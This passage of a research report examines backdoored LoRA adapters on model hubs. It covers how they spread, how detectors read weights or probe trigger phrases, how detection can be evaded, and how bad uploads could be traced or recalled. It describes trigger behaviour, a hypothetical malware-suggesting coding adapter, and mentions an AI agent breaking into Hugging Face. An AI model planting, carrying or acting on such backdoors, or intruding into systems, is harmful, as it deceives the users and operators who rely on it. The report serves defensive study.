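| Outbreeding depression | Merging breaks up skills that depend on each other | No, in simulation only |
| Mating systems | How widely models choose merge partners matters | No, in simulation only |

None of these experiments included a hidden behavior, and most of the language-model results come from only three to five training runs. The framework supports the view that ordinary merging dilutes a trait found in only one parent, but it doesn't provide a value of R for a hub.

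### Other models of spread

Several other researchers have used epidemic models for AI systems, mostly to study text or agents. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, models contamination that passes back and forth between AI models and the text they train on. The reproduction number is

R₀ = √(β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)])

The two β terms are the rates at which text and models become contaminated, the γ terms are the cleaning rates, and the μ terms are the rates at which old text and old models drop out of use. Three scenarios based on public figures gave R₀ values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63. Wang calls the scenarios illustrative and does not claim to have measured it. The contamination is synthetic text that makes later models worse, not a planted behavior.

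Spread between agents that pass messages or files to each other is closer to a real epidemic, because it can happen without a person approving each step. *AgentWorm* (2026) multiplies an assumed five contacts per agent by the measured chance of infecting each one, which gives R₀ values between 2.0 and 4.2, depending on the model. This calculation has the same form as m times s, where m is the assumed number of contacts.

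*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead tracked which agents infected which others in simulated groups. Each agent infected early in a run passed the attack to 1.66 others on average, and each one infected somewhat later passed it to 0.79. Even among agents with plenty of time left, 43% infected no others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the infections. Spread was as uneven across those agents as one would expect it to be across hub uploads, although the attack spread through the agents' memories and not their weights. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed, and leaves R₀ to be estimated for each deployment.

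Two other papers use the plasmid comparison, but neither applies it to adapters. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares plasmids to strategies that agents pick up from each other's text, code or files, and notes that agents, unlike bacteria, can plan ahead. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares plasmids to tool descriptions that an agent loads when needed and later drops.

The distinction in *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) between controls on growth and controls on inheritance is useful for hubs. In the branching model, limiting how many people copy a suspect upload would lower m, and a merging method that removes hidden behaviors would lower s.

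Nobody has fitted any of these models to hub data. Laufer and colleagues come closest, but they traced traits such as license and language from parent to child, which a program can read from a model's page. Estimating R for a hidden behavior would mean testing the descendants of a known carrier one by one, including those whose uploaders never named the parent model.

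## How well can adapters be screened for hidden behaviors?

In the laboratory, researchers can often identify backdoored adapters with more than 95% accuracy if they designed the test for that kind of backdoor. Accuracy can fall to chance when the attack, the base model or even the adapter's rank is unfamiliar. Malicious adapters are also probably rare, so a test with nearly perfect published results could flag about 200 harmless adapters on a hub for every malicious one.

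Some tests examine only the adapter's weights. Others run the adapter on test inputs or monitor its internal activity while people use it. All of them look for learned behavior, unlike the hubs' own scanners, which look for malicious code.

### Reading the weights

Reading the weights is quick and doesn't require guessing the trigger. It also suits adapters, because the file contains only what training changed.

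Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, compared 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. A correction of rank r is a sum of r simple patterns, each with its own strength, called a singular value and written σ. A backdoor links one trigger to one response, so a single strong pattern may be enough for it, while an ordinary skill usually needs many. One useful measure is therefore the strongest pattern's share of the total:

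σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

If four patterns are equally strong, the share is 25%. If their strengths are 17, 1, 1 and 1, it is 85%.

The detector combines this share with four other measures: the strength of the top pattern, the overall size of the correction, how evenly the strength is spread, and whether a few weights have extreme values. It compares each measure with the average for clean adapters. On a held-out test set, it correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 backdoored ones, an accuracy of 97%.

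A later version of the paper reports perfect separation on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. However, adapter weights differ so much between model families that anyone using the detector on a new family must first calibrate it on labeled examples, including backdoored ones.

A simpler measure comes from Travis Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle trained adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a security filter that labels incoming messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoored versions labeled a malicious message harmless if it began with a certain technical citation. They still labeled about 95% of ordinary messages correctly.

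Each adapter contained 196 corrections, one for each of seven matrices in 28 layers. Lelle measured the size of every correction and how much the sizes varied within each adapter. All 30 backdoored adapters had more variation than any of the four clean ones. The backdoor seems to cause this by enlarging some corrections more than others. On average, corrections to the feed-forward matrices were 2% to 3% larger than in clean adapters, while corrections to the attention matrices were only 0.4% to 1.4% larger.

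A further experiment suggests that the feed-forward matrices also carry the behavior. While running a backdoored adapter on triggered messages, Lelle replaced the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix in four neighboring layers with a clean adapter's output. This lowered the attack success rate from 73% to as low as 3%. Doing the same with one kind of attention matrix never lowered the rate below 47%.

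The margin between clean and backdoored adapters was only about 1%, and it disappeared when Lelle repeated the test on a larger model. The scores in this table are AUC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
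|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, feed-forward only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Clean and backdoored adapters tested | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 | 3 and 3 |

Training starts from random numbers, so even clean adapters trained on the same data differ slightly. The backdoor shifted the variation in size by about four times the normal spread between clean adapters in the 1.5-billion-weight model, but by only a quarter of that spread in the 7-billion-weight model. The larger model was also easier to backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 96%, compared with 31% for the smaller model.

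A cutoff set for one rank also doesn't work for another. Lelle's cutoff for rank-16 adapters missed all the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all the clean ones at rank 32. A hub could easily fix this by keeping a separate cutoff for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file gives its rank.

The two studies differ on what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues relied heavily on the strongest pattern's share, but in Lelle's adapters such measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing. This may be because the backdoors did different things. The first team's example is an adapter that writes a fixed, unusual word, which may need a strong new pattern of its own. Lelle's backdoor only had to choose a label that the filter already used. The studies also examined different layers and matrices, which may explain part of the difference.

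Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained a neural network to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones instead of choosing a measure themselves. The network's input is the adapter's corrections to the attention matrices, which for Llama-2-7B are 64 matrices of about 17 million numbers each. They trained and tested it on 13,300 adapters they had built. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% for all seven base language models, including one with 13 billion weights, so model size alone doesn't make weight reading fail. In one experiment, about 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

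The network was much worse at recognizing attacks it had not been trained on. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attacks and tested it on each of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on three attacks and averaging several networks raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. This is encouraging, but all four attacks were established ways of planting triggers in text, and a new attack might differ from them more than they differ from one another.

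A base model with matrices of a different size needs a newly trained detection network. For one LoRA variant that adjusts its rank during training, the network ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

Neither *PEFTGuard* nor the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines feed-forward matrices. Many newer adapters modify these matrices, and both Lelle's experiment and *LoRATK* suggest that backdoors depend heavily on them, so a hub would need to extend both detectors to cover them.

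### Finding the trigger in the weights

A flag is more useful if it comes with a suspected trigger, because someone can then test that trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. If fine-tuning trained the model to react to one token (a word or piece of a word), its early layers should respond to that token differently than the base model's do.

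Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes acted on it. This raw ranking was almost useless, because any fine-tuning strengthens the response to many of the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore ranked the tokens again by how far each one's score exceeded its average in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

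The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two small models. One of the models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so these matches are very unlikely to be luck. A related test, which checks whether a model has a backdoor, flagged none of six clean models.

These were fully fine-tuned models with well under a billion weights, not adapters. The method also needs the right base model for comparison, which is a problem when an uploader hasn't named it. Finding the trigger this way doesn't remove the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

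Weight analysis may be less effective on larger models. Khilar quotes a conclusion from TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoors, that the method works best on small models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues, whose work Khilar summarizes, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network so that no efficient test of the weights can find it. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Most of the adapter attacks described here instead involve training on poisoned examples, and Kaneko argues that if a model can learn a trigger from examples, an inspector can recover it.

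### Running the adapter on test inputs

The obvious way to find a backdoor is to try many possible triggers and see whether the adapter misbehaves. The tester doesn't need the exact trigger if the backdoor also responds to similar inputs. Lelle studied which inputs are similar enough to activate it.

The trigger was a citation of one document in a series of internet standards. Lelle put 42 different phrases, including the trigger, in front of malicious messages and counted how often the filter labeled them harmless. These are the results for an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples:

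| Phrase before the message | Malicious messages labeled harmless |
|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 100% |
| Other citations from the same series, with a section number | 96% |
| Other citations from the same series, no section number | 90% |
| Citations of other technical standards, with a section number | 17% |
| Legal citations | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

Lelle had expected the model to learn the general form of a technical citation, but it learned to recognize the series name instead. A tester would find the backdoor by trying one citation from that series, but might well miss it by trying only similar citations from other bodies.

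It is hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will learn. When Lelle trained Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, two of the three adapters responded mainly to the ordinary word at the start of the trigger. Phrases that began with the same letters, including a meaningless one, activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, while other phrases activated it 6% to 10% of the time. With a second, longer trigger on the small Qwen model, the backdoor responded to slight rewordings 58% to 70% of the time and to almost nothing else.

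Lelle turned these observations into a test with 21 phrases. The test calculates the average success rate across the phrases, and the gap between the highest rate and that average. A large gap suggests that the adapter responds to one particular phrase, while a high average suggests a backdoor that responds to many.

When the test left out the actual trigger but included other citations from its series, it caught all 30 backdoored adapters and flagged none of the four clean ones. With no citations from the series, it caught 25 using the gap and 26 using the average. The adapters it missed all had fairly weak backdoors. The same cutoffs also worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama, so this test transferred to new models better than Lelle's weight measure did, although the samples were small.

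The second trigger was harder to detect. When Lelle left out every phrase related to it, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three backdoored ones, so the gap did not distinguish them. The average clearly exceeded its cutoff for only two of the three backdoored adapters. The clean adapter's gap was also above the original cutoff of 0.025, so the test would have wrongly flagged it. Lelle was using a longer list of phrases by then, which made it more likely that at least one would score high by chance.

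Lelle's test also requires the tester to know what counts as misbehavior. That is easy for a security filter, where labeling a malicious message as harmless is plainly wrong, but the tester may not know what to look for in an adapter that writes stories or gives advice.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried to extract a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Their scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models' tendency to memorize poisoned training examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention.

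According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed backdoor response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that wrote insecure code, where the response varies. These results are a large advance on those of an earlier contest that Khilar describes, in which one approach to recovering triggers did about as well as trying random sentences.

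The scanner depends on memorization, which doesn't always happen. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of it in their own backdoored model. Their method instead trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts that activate it.

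In one test, the suspect model quoted a villain whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The difference between the models was about 200 standard deviations above normal on such prompts, and about four on prompts that were only close to the trigger. Even the smaller difference can help, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have prompts on a related subject than prompts containing the trigger.

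Haselhorst and colleagues applied the method to 12 models with backdoors, political censorship and other hidden behaviors, and ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the suspect and its imitation differed. Groups related to the hidden behavior generally ranked much higher than chance would predict. The researchers generated most of the groups without reference to any trigger, but specified a few on related subjects, which they thought any large collection would contain. A tester with less suitable prompts might learn less. The method also produces a list for a person to interpret, not a verdict, and requires a separate training run for each suspect.

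### Watching the adapter in use

A user could also accept that an adapter might be backdoored and block the inputs that set it off. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this by watching the r numbers that each correction's matrix A produces for every token. A trigger tends to make these numbers unusually large at one or a few tokens, so the researchers score each correction with

M × log(1 + M / average)

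M is the largest size of these numbers at any token in the prompt, and the average covers all the prompt's tokens. If the largest size is 10 and the average is 1, the score is about 24. If every token has a size of 10, the score is only about 7, because the activity isn't concentrated on one token.

Before an adapter is used, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of corrections whose scores vary least, since a sudden change is easiest to detect there. It then rejects any prompt whose average score across those corrections is unusually high.

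Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters, one for each combination of five base models, five attacks and three harmful behaviors. It rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs and let through 96.59% of clean ones. When it monitored every correction instead of just the steadiest 5%, it caught 81% of triggered inputs. Another method, which looks for out-of-place words in the prompt, caught 72%. LoRAScan takes about 12 seconds to prepare an adapter and about 30 milliseconds to run each check.

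LoRAScan's cutoff was meant to reject about one clean prompt in 1,000, but it rejected 34 in 1,000. At that rate, someone who sends 100 innocent prompts a day would have three or four refused. All 75 adapters tested contained backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how often LoRAScan would reject prompts from users of clean adapters, who are presumably the great majority.

LoRAScan also needs the adapter as a separate file, because the A matrix can't be read once someone has merged the adapter into a base model. More general methods can monitor a whole model's activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions simple classifiers that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, but these results also came from controlled experiments.

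Obidov and colleagues used the same adapters to compare LoRAScan with attempts to remove the backdoor. Quantizing the model hardly helped. Two of the three harmful behaviors still appeared on every triggered input, and the third on 82% to 88%, about as often as before. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic suggesting that rounding the weights should leave most backdoors intact.

Fine-tuning on clean examples worked much better, reducing the average attack success rate from 97% to 9%, but it could make the model less safe in other ways. After fine-tuning, the backdoored Llama-3 model complied with 52% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, up from 3%.

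### Behaviors without a trigger

Most of these methods would probably miss a disposition that has no trigger. LoRAScan looks for unusual prompts, but a general tendency can affect the response to every prompt. The imitation method has a similar weakness. If the suspect model flatters its users in ordinary conversation, the second model will learn to flatter them too, so the difference between the two will disappear.

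An adapter's weights may still help with screening. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that adapters' weight changes differed mainly by training objective, in a collection that included adapters that had drifted toward complying with harmful requests. However, a detector based on this finding might identify an adapter's training method rather than its behavior, so it could also flag the work of honest developers who used the same method for a good purpose.

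The most direct test for a disposition is still to compare many answers from the adapted model and the base model. Any test that runs each adapter separately would miss a behavior split between two adapters.

### How thorough were the tests?

The four studies of detectors for adapters vary greatly in scale:

| Study | Adapters | Base models | Backdoors | Tested against an attacker who knew the detector? |
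|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, first version | 500 | 1 | 2 kinds of trigger | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 13,300 | 7 language models | 4 standard attacks and 2 ready-made poisoned datasets | Yes |
| Lelle | More than 80 | 3 | 2 triggers | No |
| Obidov and colleagues | 75 | 5 | 5 attacks, 3 behaviors | No |

Khilar and Haselhorst and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the detection method. In the three studies that ran such tests, some of these attackers escaped detection without weakening their backdoor, while others could escape only by damaging the backdoor or the model.

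These studies used adapters that the researchers made themselves or took from a research benchmark. Adapters on hubs are far more varied, since thousands of people train them with different software, ranks and data. Some list the wrong base model, and some barely change the model. A detector trained on more uniform laboratory adapters may wrongly flag many of these. The false alarm rate on a real hub is therefore probably higher than the published rate, though none of these studies measured it.

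The published false-alarm rates are also uncertain because some studies tested few clean models. Lelle's test flagged none of four clean adapters, but a test that wrongly flags half of all clean adapters would still flag none of four about once in 16 tries. Microsoft found no false alarms among 13 clean models, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found one false alarm among 50, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%.

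### Screening 100,000 adapters

Small differences in the false alarm rate matter a great deal when bad adapters are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 10 contain a backdoor. A detector catches 97% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, which is close to what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
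|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored adapters | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 99,990 clean adapters | 1,999.8 | 97,990.2 |

The detector flags about 2,010 adapters, and fewer than 10 of them are backdoored. The share of flags that are right is

9.7 / (9.7 + 1,999.8) = 0.5%

or about 1 in 207. A hub that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about 2,000 people's harmless work to get rid of 10 bad files.

Nobody knows how many bad adapters there are, so the figure of 10 is hypothetical. If there were 1,000, about a third of the flagged adapters would be bad. With 10, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the flagged adapters to be bad. Confirming that rate would require testing about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, far more than any of these studies used.

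The detector is still useful because it reduces the number of adapters that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 2,000 while missing almost none of those with backdoors. An adapter that passes has about a 1 in 330,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the test. That holds only if the detector can recognize the attack, and a pass may mean very little if the attack is unfamiliar.

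### What a second stage of checking could do

A hub could apply a second test to the flagged adapters. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the two tests make their mistakes independently. How the hub combines them makes a large difference:

| Rule | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.7 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
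| Flag if either test is positive | 9.99 | 3,960 | 0.25% |
| Flag only if both are positive | 9.4 | 40 | 19% |

Lelle proposes flagging an adapter if either the weight test or the behavioral test is positive. On the small Qwen model, this caught every backdoored adapter, because the weight test found the ones that the behavioral test missed. This rule makes sense for someone deciding whether to install one adapter, who can easily choose another if it is flagged. A hub screening everything would do better to flag only adapters that test positive on both, since that leaves about 50, few enough for people to examine individually.

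The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If both tests examine the adapter's weights, a harmless adapter with an unusual rank or training method may fail both, and the second test will remove few false alarms. The second stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the adapter's behavior. *W2T* (2026), a study of what LoRA weights reveal, also recommends treating weight analysis as an aid, not a definitive judgment of an adapter's safety.

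Checking the weights first also saves computation. Lelle's weight test takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, while the behavioral test needs about 1,200 short answers per adapter. Testing the whole hub would therefore take 120 million answers, but testing the 2,000 flagged adapters would take only 2.4 million. Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires training a new model for each suspect, but it would be practical for the last 50.

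The best evidence from screening is a working trigger, a phrase that makes an otherwise normal adapter behave harmfully. Anyone can repeat the demonstration, so false alarms from earlier tests no longer matter. Methods that suggest triggers are therefore valuable even if they work on only some models. If a tester finds no trigger, the adapter may be clean, or the tester may not have tried the right phrase.

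## How could a bad upload be traced, recalled or kept out?

Hubs can take down a bad upload within hours once someone has shown what it does. They are much worse at finding models that others have built from it, and they have no reliable way to reach everyone who already has a copy.

A hypothetical case shows where the gaps are. A useful coding adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has a backdoor in its weights. When a user asks for help installing a certain program, the model suggests a command that downloads malware. By the time anyone notices, the adapter has 20,000 downloads, several accounts have published compressed models that include it, and others have merged it with their own adapters.

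### Finding it

Hugging Face's scanners would probably miss this adapter. The site checks files with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, every time an uploader changes a repository (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Its file pages also show results from VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs (VirusTotal, 2025), and the security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply further scan results. All these scanners look for malicious code, so an adapter in the Safetensors format would pass.

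The scans can also miss malicious code. The July 2026 documentation describes scanning every file, but KIberblick reports that by late November it covered only files under 2 gigabytes. That limit hardly affects adapters, which are often tens of megabytes, but a model with 8 billion weights exceeds it even at 4 bits per weight. A missing badge can mean that the scan is still waiting or has failed. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked dangerous on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones are unmarked.

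An outsider, perhaps a user who thought the command looked odd, would therefore have to find the backdoor. Hugging Face's *Moderation* describes how to report it. The person chooses a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description, and the site opens a public discussion. None of the reasons fits a security flaw. The attacker could also learn from a public report that someone has found the backdoor, and everybody else could learn how to use it. The company accepts private reports too. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member called no-mad cites one when telling the owner of a demo app why the site had flagged it.

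At this stage, there is no routine test of what popular adapters do. Laboratory detectors could help choose which ones to examine, although they often fail on unfamiliar attacks.

### Taking it down

Hugging Face's content policy clearly covers the coding adapter. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, which reproduces the policy's May 2026 wording, lists content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and content meant to transmit or generate malicious code. Violations are "subject to immediate action".

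An adapter that secretly recommended one brand of medicine would be a harder case, because it wouldn't contain malicious code or attack computers. The company could still remove it, since ConductAtlas notes that the policy reserves the right to moderate new kinds of AI content. But moderators would have to decide whether the bias was deliberate, accidental or just an unpopular opinion.

The site acts quickly on clear cases. It disabled the 13 repositories from the AI-built malware campaign on the day they appeared, and the five malicious GGUF models within three days of the scan that found them. Its response is less predictable when a case is unclear. After removing a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, it left up others that advertise similar uses, including one that its makers say has produced working ransomware in tests, according to Stokel-Walker.

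ConductAtlas points out that the policy also sets no notice periods or deadlines for resolving complaints. For comparison, GitHub, the main site for sharing code, usually restricts dangerous code by requiring visitors to log in. It treats removal as a last resort, tries to contact the owner and offers an appeal.

A hub can remove only its own copy of an adapter. Under pressure from payment processors, the image-model site Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would soon ban models of real people. Users organized on Discord, copied the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found them. Fewer people would try to preserve a backdoored adapter, because hardly anyone wants the backdoor. Most people with a copy would probably delete it if they knew about the backdoor, so a recall could achieve a lot just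 by telling them.

### Tracing its derivatives

Exact copies are the easiest to find. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and two different files practically never have the same one. KIberblick used hashes to match the malicious copy on Ollama without downloading the model. Hubs could share lists of hashes from known malicious files and automatically block matching uploads. But changing a single byte produces a new hash, so these lists would stop little more than careless copying.

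Hugging Face may already have a better way to trace copies of a bad file. Hugging Face's *Xet* describes a storage system that splits files into chunks and stores identical chunks only once, so in principle the company could look up which other files share chunks with a bad one. This would find a GGUF file whose uploader had changed the template but kept the weights, but not a merge or a newly quantized version, where nearly every number differs. The company presents the system as a way to save space and speed up transfers, not as a recall tool.

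To find adapters derived from a bad upload, the hub would start with the parents that uploaders declare. If 60% of uploaders name the parent, for example, the hub can trace 60% of the adapter's children, 36% of its grandchildren and 22% of its great-grandchildren, because every uploader in the chain must have named the parent. The documentation on scanning describes a warning for the repository that contains the unsafe file, but none for its derivatives. Earlier removals have left only broken links.

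The hub could find undeclared merges by comparing weights. Suppose D is the bad adapter's correction to one of the base model's matrices and M is the difference between a suspect model's matrix and the original. If the other ingredients of the merge are nearly perpendicular to D, the share of the bad adapter in the merge is about

c = ⟨M, D⟩ / ⟨D, D⟩

The brackets mean multiplying the two grids number by number and adding up the results. A value near 0.5 would suggest that someone had merged in the adapter at half strength.

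This should work even for merges of many adapters. If a merge averages eight perpendicular corrections of equal size, its cosine similarity to each of them is 1/√8, or about 0.35. Unrelated image classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had an average similarity of 0.042. Adapters trained on similar tasks would be more alike, so the hub would need to set its cutoff using real adapters. The lineage studies described earlier didn't test this on a recalled adapter. The method also needs the right base model.

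Shared weights don't prove that the backdoor still works, but once researchers know the trigger, they can test for the backdoor directly. This makes tracing far easier than the original search. If the backdoor still activates on 55% of prompts containing the trigger after a merge, ten test prompts will almost certainly reveal it. If it activates on only 10%, a tester needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running 29 prompts on each of the 796 LoRA adapters listed under Llama-3.1-8B in 2025 would take about 23,000 short answers, a small job for any hub.

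### Warning users and removing copies

The hub counts downloads of the adapter but often can't identify who made them, because anyone can download most public models without an account. Some uploaders restrict access and require users to accept conditions, as the account behind the GLM-5.3 hacking model does with another version. This creates a list of recipients who could be warned in a recall. But the list goes to the uploader, who in this case is the attacker, so the hub would have to send the warning itself.

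Disabling an adapter's page works as a crude recall for software that downloads the adapter every time it starts, because the download fails and somebody investigates. It does not affect computers that have saved a copy.

Other kinds of software have better systems. GitHub alerts a project's developers when one of the packages they use has a known security flaw. The Python Package Index, where Python programmers share code, can quarantine a suspicious project so that nobody can install it while staff investigate. A similar service for models would keep a public list of bad files and any files known to derive from them, and programs such as LM Studio would check the list before loading a file.

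Security companies sell tools for keeping bad uploads out. Cisco lets customers block risky Hugging Face models on their own networks, and Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* mentions automatic blocking for users of the company's paid product. These protections don't cover a hobbyist running a role-play adapter at home.

An announcement also has to include enough detail to be useful. Publishing the trigger would let everyone test their own merges, but it would also let strangers set off the backdoor in any public service that still used the adapter. A hub could reduce this risk by contacting large users first, or by offering a service that tests a model without revealing the trigger.

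Removing the adapter is simple if it is still a separate file. A company that has merged it into a model can rebuild the model from clean components if it kept a record of the originals. It could also subtract the adapter's weight changes, but quantizing makes that inexact. Fine-tuning on clean examples is a worse choice. In Obidov and colleagues' tests, it weakened backdoors but also made a model comply with many more harmful requests.

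Even a simple case takes a lot of work to handle. After the GGUF attacks, KIberblick advised companies to search their servers, saved downloads and internal model collections, using hashes to find renamed files. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing happened. KIberblick also advised companies to stop using any bad file but keep it until they know whether they need it as evidence, and to check which commands their agents have run.

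### Pinned versions, signatures and bills of materials

The simplest precaution that would make a recall easier is to pin a version, which means recording a file's exact version and hash and using only that version. Hugging Face keeps a version history for each repository, so pinning takes one extra setting.

Pinning protects users from later changes. Someone who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would not have received the malicious template added that day. But pinning can also keep people on a bad version. If an honest author discovers a misaligned disposition and uploads a corrected adapter, everyone who pinned the old version still has the problem. And when an owner responds to a malware warning by deleting the file, it may remain in the repository's history.

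Uploaders can also sign their files. The uploader computes a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models this way. Hugging Face also lets uploaders sign their changes. Signing takes little more time than reading the files once.

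A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures would expose most impersonators and anyone who took over a deleted account's name, if users knew which key to expect. They would also help if an intruder changed files on the hub. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained several of the credentials that the site's services use, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Users currently have to rely on the company's word that it found no tampering with public models, but signatures would let them check for themselves.

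None of this would have stopped the coding adapter. Its author could have signed it under a consistent pseudonym and built a good reputation before adding the backdoor. Each merged or compressed copy is also a new file, which whoever made it would have to sign.

A bill of materials, which lists everything that went into a product, could let a hub trace a bad adapter's derivatives in seconds. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and training data. For a merge, the useful entries would be the hash of every parent, its strength in the merge, and the data or models used for any further training.

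Getting people to fill in a bill of materials is difficult. Most models on Hugging Face don't name a base model, and few adapter authors publish all their training data. Merging programs could write most of the record automatically, since they already have to read the parent files. Training data is harder to record, because authors may not know where it came from or may not have the right to share it. An attacker would leave out the incriminating entry, so readers can trust a bill of materials that looks complete only as much as they trust its author.

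### Adapters made to resist merging

Another approach tries to prevent unwanted merges altogether. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, describe an adapter that works at full strength and fails when someone scales it up or down, as most merges do. They call the method TRAP². During training it minimizes

error at full strength − λ × (average error at other strengths)

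The constant λ sets how much the training rewards failure at the wrong strength. The average gives smaller strengths extra weight because they would otherwise have little influence on the training.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on eight image-recognition tasks and three versions of the image model CLIP. In each merge, they combined one protected adapter with seven ordinary ones. The table gives average accuracy, with Task Arithmetic as the merging method:

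| Model | No adapter | Ordinary adapter alone | Protected adapter alone | Merge of eight ordinary adapters | Merge with one protected adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 42.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 48.3% | 23.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 60.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 62.9% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 54.6% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 49.2% | 14.7% |

The protected adapters worked as well as before when used alone, but adding just one to a merge was enough to make the result worse than the model with no adapter. Merges without protected adapters also performed poorly, so few people would have wanted them. The damage varied with the merging method. On ViT-L/14, protection lowered the merged model's accuracy from 66.2% to 59.5% with one method and from 74.6% to 39.4% with another.

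Further training on suitable data could not easily repair the damage. On the smallest model, a merge that included a protected adapter reached 45.5% after further training, compared with 56.9% for a merge of ordinary adapters. The method also worked on math adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, but Jang and colleagues did not test larger language models.

Each training step took 1.72 times as long, but this matters less because the protected adapters reached a given accuracy sooner on five of the eight tasks. Whoever trains the adapter also has to find a good value of λ for every dataset.

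The larger drawback is the harm to other people. Merging is one of the main reasons for sharing adapters, and a protected adapter can also ruin the skills of ordinary adapters merged with it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to disrupt other people's merges, and suggest that adapter creators label protected adapters clearly.

This protection has a basic weakness as a defense against hidden behaviors, because attackers train their own malicious adapters and would leave it out. It could make an honest author's popular adapter harder to combine with a backdoor. But the *LoRATK* attack can add a small backdoor while keeping the useful adapter at full strength, and a protected adapter still works at full strength. Nobody has reported testing the attack on a protected adapter.

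### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and summarize their training data, among other duties. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider, with duties that cover only the modification. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

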